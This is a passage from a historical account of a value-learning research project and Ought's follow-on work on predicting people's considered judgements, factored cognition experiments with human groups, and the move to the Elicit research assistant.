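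Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the network couldn't start from behaviour alone. In one version, Shah and colleagues gave it the agent's reward for some tasks, so that it could learn how the agent's choices differed from those that would maximise the reward. In the other, they started it as a nearly optimal planner and let it adjust. Both versions replace a list of biases with a weaker assumption.

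Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network was only an approximate planner, and the approximation lost more accuracy than the learning gained. Shah and colleagues recommended something between learning everything and assuming everything. Their finding about approximation reflects the networks of 2019 and may not hold for today's, but a starting assumption is needed however good the network is.

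In 2024 Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied what an observer can learn about people who don't discount exponentially, including hyperbolic discounters like those the project modelled. They proved that IRL generally can't recover enough about such a person's reward function to identify the best course of action for them.

In the procrastination problem, suppose the observer knows that a person is Naive, makes no random errors and has k = 2, and sees that they never do the work. If R is 0.5, the task isn't worth doing and the person is right to leave it. If R is 3.5, they should do it on the first day, but they put it off until the deadline, when it is worth −1 + 2.7/3 = −0.1 to them and they give up. The behaviour is the same in both cases, but the right advice is opposite. The observer's model of the bias is correct, so misspecification doesn't cause this ambiguity. Varying the cost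 of the work would help separate the two cases, but an observer who only watches can't do that.

In other work, Skalse and Abate ask how much misspecification IRL can tolerate before its conclusions fail. They cite the 2016 paper as an example of reducing misspecification by adding detail to the model by hand, and contrast it with attempts to learn the model from data.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues (May 2026) consider people who are still learning, a case the project left open. Carol, who walked to the closed noodle shop, was wrong about one fact in a town she otherwise understood, but a newcomer may not know how the town works at all. Their early choices may reflect what they don't yet know more than what they like. This problem had already come up in the textbook's source file for the chapter on reinforcement learning, in a comment that doesn't appear on the finished page. According to the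 comment, people often don't know the structure of the world they are acting in, and there are many possible models of how they learn, most with a good deal of randomness or arbitrary settings, which makes precise predictions hard.

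## Ought and the turn to people's considered judgements

Watching Bob smoke can't settle whether he values smoking, but someone could ask him to think hard about it and report his conclusion. A computer could learn to predict such conclusions. Evans and Stuhlmüller began working on this approach while the 2015 grant was still running.

In September 2016 Kumar listed two studies in progress. "Predicting Expensive Human Judgments from Cheap Signals", by Evans, Stuhlmüller and David Krueger, aimed to automate a person's considered judgement. "Reinforcement Learning with a Human Teacher", by Evans, Stuhlmüller and David Abel, looked at how people can guide a system that learns by trial and error from rewards.

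### Teachers who are expensive to ask

The teacher study led to two papers, both of which acknowledge the 2015 grant. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes programs placed between a learning system and its surroundings that let a person block dangerous actions. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person do this for about four and a half hours while a system learned an Atari game, then trained a neural network to take over the blocking. The method prevented every "catastrophe" in two games and most of them in a third. Both papers are about avoiding accidents during training, not inferring anyone's values.

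Krueger worked on a problem closer to the first study. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Leike and colleagues (2016) considered a system that loses something each time it sees its reward, as it would if a person had to stop and judge the action. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested this with two slot machines, one that pays 1 on 20 per cent of plays and one that pays 1 on 80 per cent. The player keeps all winnings but is charged 0.5 to see the result of a play. Playing the better machine earns 0.3 more per play than choosing at random, so five plays on it recover the 1.5 spent on three looks. A standard planning algorithm almost never looked, because it simulated random play afterwards, which makes the information useless. Schulze and Evans's version simulated learning from the results, and did nearly as well as possible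 when there were more than 15 plays. The grant supported Krueger, Evans and Salvatier on the first of these papers and only Evans on the second.

### Predicting the answer instead of explaining the action

The team called a judgement "slow" if it takes careful reasoning, research or discussion. *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans's slides for a 2017 workshop, described an agent that takes whichever action people would most approve of after slow judgement.

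The earlier method needs a model of temptation to infer from Fred's smoking that he wants to quit. The new method instead predicts what Fred would say about smoking after thinking it through. Fred separates his wants from his mistakes himself, so the researchers don't need a complete list of human biases. They can also check the prediction by giving Fred time to think and then asking him, whereas they can't observe his utility function directly.

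The method still assumes that a person's real preference is whatever they conclude after long thought. Bob is a difficult case for this assumption because, if he is in denial about the risks, more thought might correct him or might only give him better excuses.

### The 2018 study

The first study was written up as *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), which credits the 2015 grant with supporting Evans and Stuhlmüller. The paper gives a safety reason for the new approach. Developers could have an AI system decide as a person would at every step, instead of giving it the person's goals, but this is promising only if the system imitates careful decisions.

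Careful decisions are expensive to collect. If checking the facts in a lecture takes five hours, a million such checks are out of reach. The researchers therefore wanted to train on many quick judgements and only a few slow ones. They recruited volunteers through social media and gave them two tasks:

- Estimation: is a blue whale lighter than 50,000 kg? Volunteers gave a probability after 15 seconds, could revise it over the next 60 seconds, and again over a further 180. They could not look anything up.
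- Political fact-checking: is a politician's statement true? The three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and volunteers could search the web.

More than 800 people took part. They gave 18,577 judgements on 2,379 estimation questions and 7,974 judgements on 1,769 political statements.

The algorithms had to predict a particular person's slow answer, whether or not it was correct. The score is the average squared error, so predicting 50 per cent for someone who answered 90 per cent gives an error of 0.4² = 0.16. For the "few slow" columns below, the researchers hid about 97 per cent of the slow judgements during training.

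| Method | Estimation, all slow | Estimation, few slow | Politics, all slow | Politics, few slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Neural network using question and person | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Typical answer, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

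Quick judgements helped. With few slow judgements to learn from, the regression kept 60 per cent of its advantage over a constant prediction of 50 per cent on estimation, and about 70 per cent on politics. But this was partly because the quick and slow answers were so alike, which made the problem easier than the one the researchers had set out to study. The regression also ignored the wording of the question and who was answering, so it could not usefully predict answers to a question that nobody had answered.

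Evans and colleagues concluded that their data had serious limitations. Half the volunteers answered five questions or fewer in each task. The differences between people were hard to tell from noise, and the best two-thirds may all have been equally accurate. There were too few questions for an algorithm to learn which ones people find hard, and the language models the team tried mostly memorised the examples. The "slow" judgements were not very slow, at just over four minutes for estimation and eight for politics, and volunteers could stop sooner.

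The choice of tasks matters even more for a project about human values, because two of them asked about facts. Even excellent results on those two would not have shown that a computer can predict what people want. A third task came closer by asking researchers how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers did it for the team to use the data.

### How Ought began

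By the time of the 2018 study, Stuhlmüller had left Stanford for Ought, a non-profit he had founded. The volunteers answered the study's questions on Ought's website. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes the study as a joint project with Evans and his Oxford colleagues.

Ought existed by late 2017, when Evans's slides listed it as Stuhlmüller's affiliation. According to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)*, Ought's mission was to "leverage machine learning to help people think". Stuhlmüller expected people would eventually use AI to deliberate and make wise decisions, and thought a concrete picture of this would be easier to criticise and improve than a purely theoretical one. Open Philanthropy gave Ought $525,000 in May 2018, partly because it trusted the judgement of its technical adviser Paul Christiano, who was enthusiastic about the plan. Christiano was not independent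 of Ought, since he also gave it his own money and sat on its board.

The closest link between the 2015 grant and Ought is the people involved. A copy of Ought's team page lists Stuhlmüller, Christiano and Evans as the board and Goodman as an adviser. Stuhlmüller, Evans and Goodman wrote the 2016 paper together. Evans also worked at Ought as a research scientist from 2019, while keeping a post at Oxford.

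The shared funder is a weaker link. FLI gave Evans and Stuhlmüller a second grant, of about $225,000, titled "Factored Cognition: Amplifying Human Cognition for Safely Scalable AGI". Evans dates it 2018 to 2021, while Ought (2018) described it as covering two years. It was a separate award for different work, and it made up a small part of Ought's income. By July 2022, Ought had received about $9 million from four other funders, according to EA Forum's *Ought*.

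The 2015 project studied what people value, while Ought wanted to help people reason about any topic. The slow-judgement study was part of both, and it is the only part of Ought's early work that the 2015 grant demonstrably helped fund.

### Splitting a question into parts

Predicting careful judgements requires examples of careful judgement, but a person's thinking is mostly hidden. Ought's answer was factored cognition, which splits a hard question into small ones that separate people or models can answer. In the thought experiment in Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a person has 15 minutes and 100 assistants, each a fast copy of that person who also has 15 minutes. If every assistant has 100 assistants too, the person has 10,100 helpers in total.

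One of the estimation questions from the 2018 study shows how the splitting works. The question was whether the weight in pounds of $600 in quarters, multiplied by the area of Canada in square miles, is below 328 million.

1. The first person asks two helpers for the weight of the coins and the area of Canada.
2. The helper responsible for the weight asks two more people how many quarters make $600 (2,400) and what one quarter weighs (0.0125 pounds), then multiplies to get 30 pounds.
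3. The other helper looks up the area, about 3.9 million square miles.
4. The first person multiplies 30 by 3.9 million, gets 117 million and answers yes.

The person who weighs the quarter never hears about Canada. Because each step is small and written down, a computer can learn to imitate it. Christiano's plan, called iterated distillation and amplification, is to train a fast system to give the same answers as the whole group. Copies of that system then serve as the assistants for harder questions, and the process repeats. Ought compared the first round of training to predicting slow judgements.

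### What happened when people tried it

Ought's first experiments used only people. In seven one-hour online sessions in late 2018, groups of seven to ten worked mostly on reading questions from the SAT, the American college-entrance test. They usually had 90 seconds for each small task. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few. In a second experiment, people worked on programming puzzles in ten-minute turns, each leaving notes for the next person. They made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four.

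Ought called these experiments exploratory and thought the groups could learn to solve the reading questions reliably with more practice and time. The puzzle result is hard to interpret because fifteen of the puzzles had fewer than five attempts. Some participants also couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, so the splitting may not have caused a failure.

Evans took part in a later experiment that tested whether people could check an argument one step at a time. Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review, make a true or false claim about it, and support the claim with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and said how likely it was to hold. If the judges found any step unconvincing, the whole claim counted as false.

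Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full two-level arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69 per cent. But the researchers had chosen the cut-offs that worked best on these same 49 arguments. Accuracy with three other settings was between 55 and 67 per cent, and calling every claim false would have been right 51 per cent of the time. The judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

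### Questions that may not split

The main objection to factored cognition is that some thinking doesn't divide into independent parts. A student solving a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook relies on ideas built up over weeks, and a hundred people with 15 minutes each may not be able to replace that learning.

The film reviews produced a smaller version of the same difficulty. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations supporting it called the activists "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant that they were immature adults. This was clear from the whole review, but the evidence was so spread out that no short quotation could correct the mistake. Another review praised a film through a long description, but no single sentence conveyed much praise.

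Ought replied that larger arguments would leave room for such nuances, and proposed letting the second expert explain an objection in words. It expected arguments five levels deep to work for more claims than arguments two levels deep. The reply is plausible in the case of the activists, since one sentence of explanation would have exposed the error. It is less convincing as a general answer, because a rule that rejects a claim over any one weak step will reject more sound claims as arguments grow. If every claim rests on three smaller ones, a two-level argument has 4 steps and a five-level one has 121. If judges wrongly rejected a sound step once in a hundred times, they would accept a sound five-level argument only 30 per cent of the time. Smaller steps would have to be much easier to judge, or the rule would have to change. The project's list of results includes no later experiment of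 this kind with people.

### From Ought to Elicit

Ought moved from experiments with people to software that used language models. By April 2022, *Ought's theory of change* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) described Ought as an applied machine-learning lab and presented its work on Elicit, an AI research assistant. That September, Ought released a software library and a tutorial, the *Factored Cognition* primer, for writing programs that split a question among several calls to a language model. Models now did the small tasks that volunteers had done. The primer contrasts supervising only a system's final results with directly supervising its reasoning steps, which depends on splitting the task into parts people can understand.

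Elicit has since separated from Ought. According to an undated MapQuest directory entry based on Ought's website, it became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) and raised $9 million from investors. Stuhlmüller, now Elicit's chief executive, writes of Ought in the past tense. He says Elicit now focuses on the life sciences, where it helps researchers and analysts bring together evidence for high-stakes decisions. Evans later studied large language models, including how truthful their answers are and how training on a narrow task can change their behaviour elsewhere.
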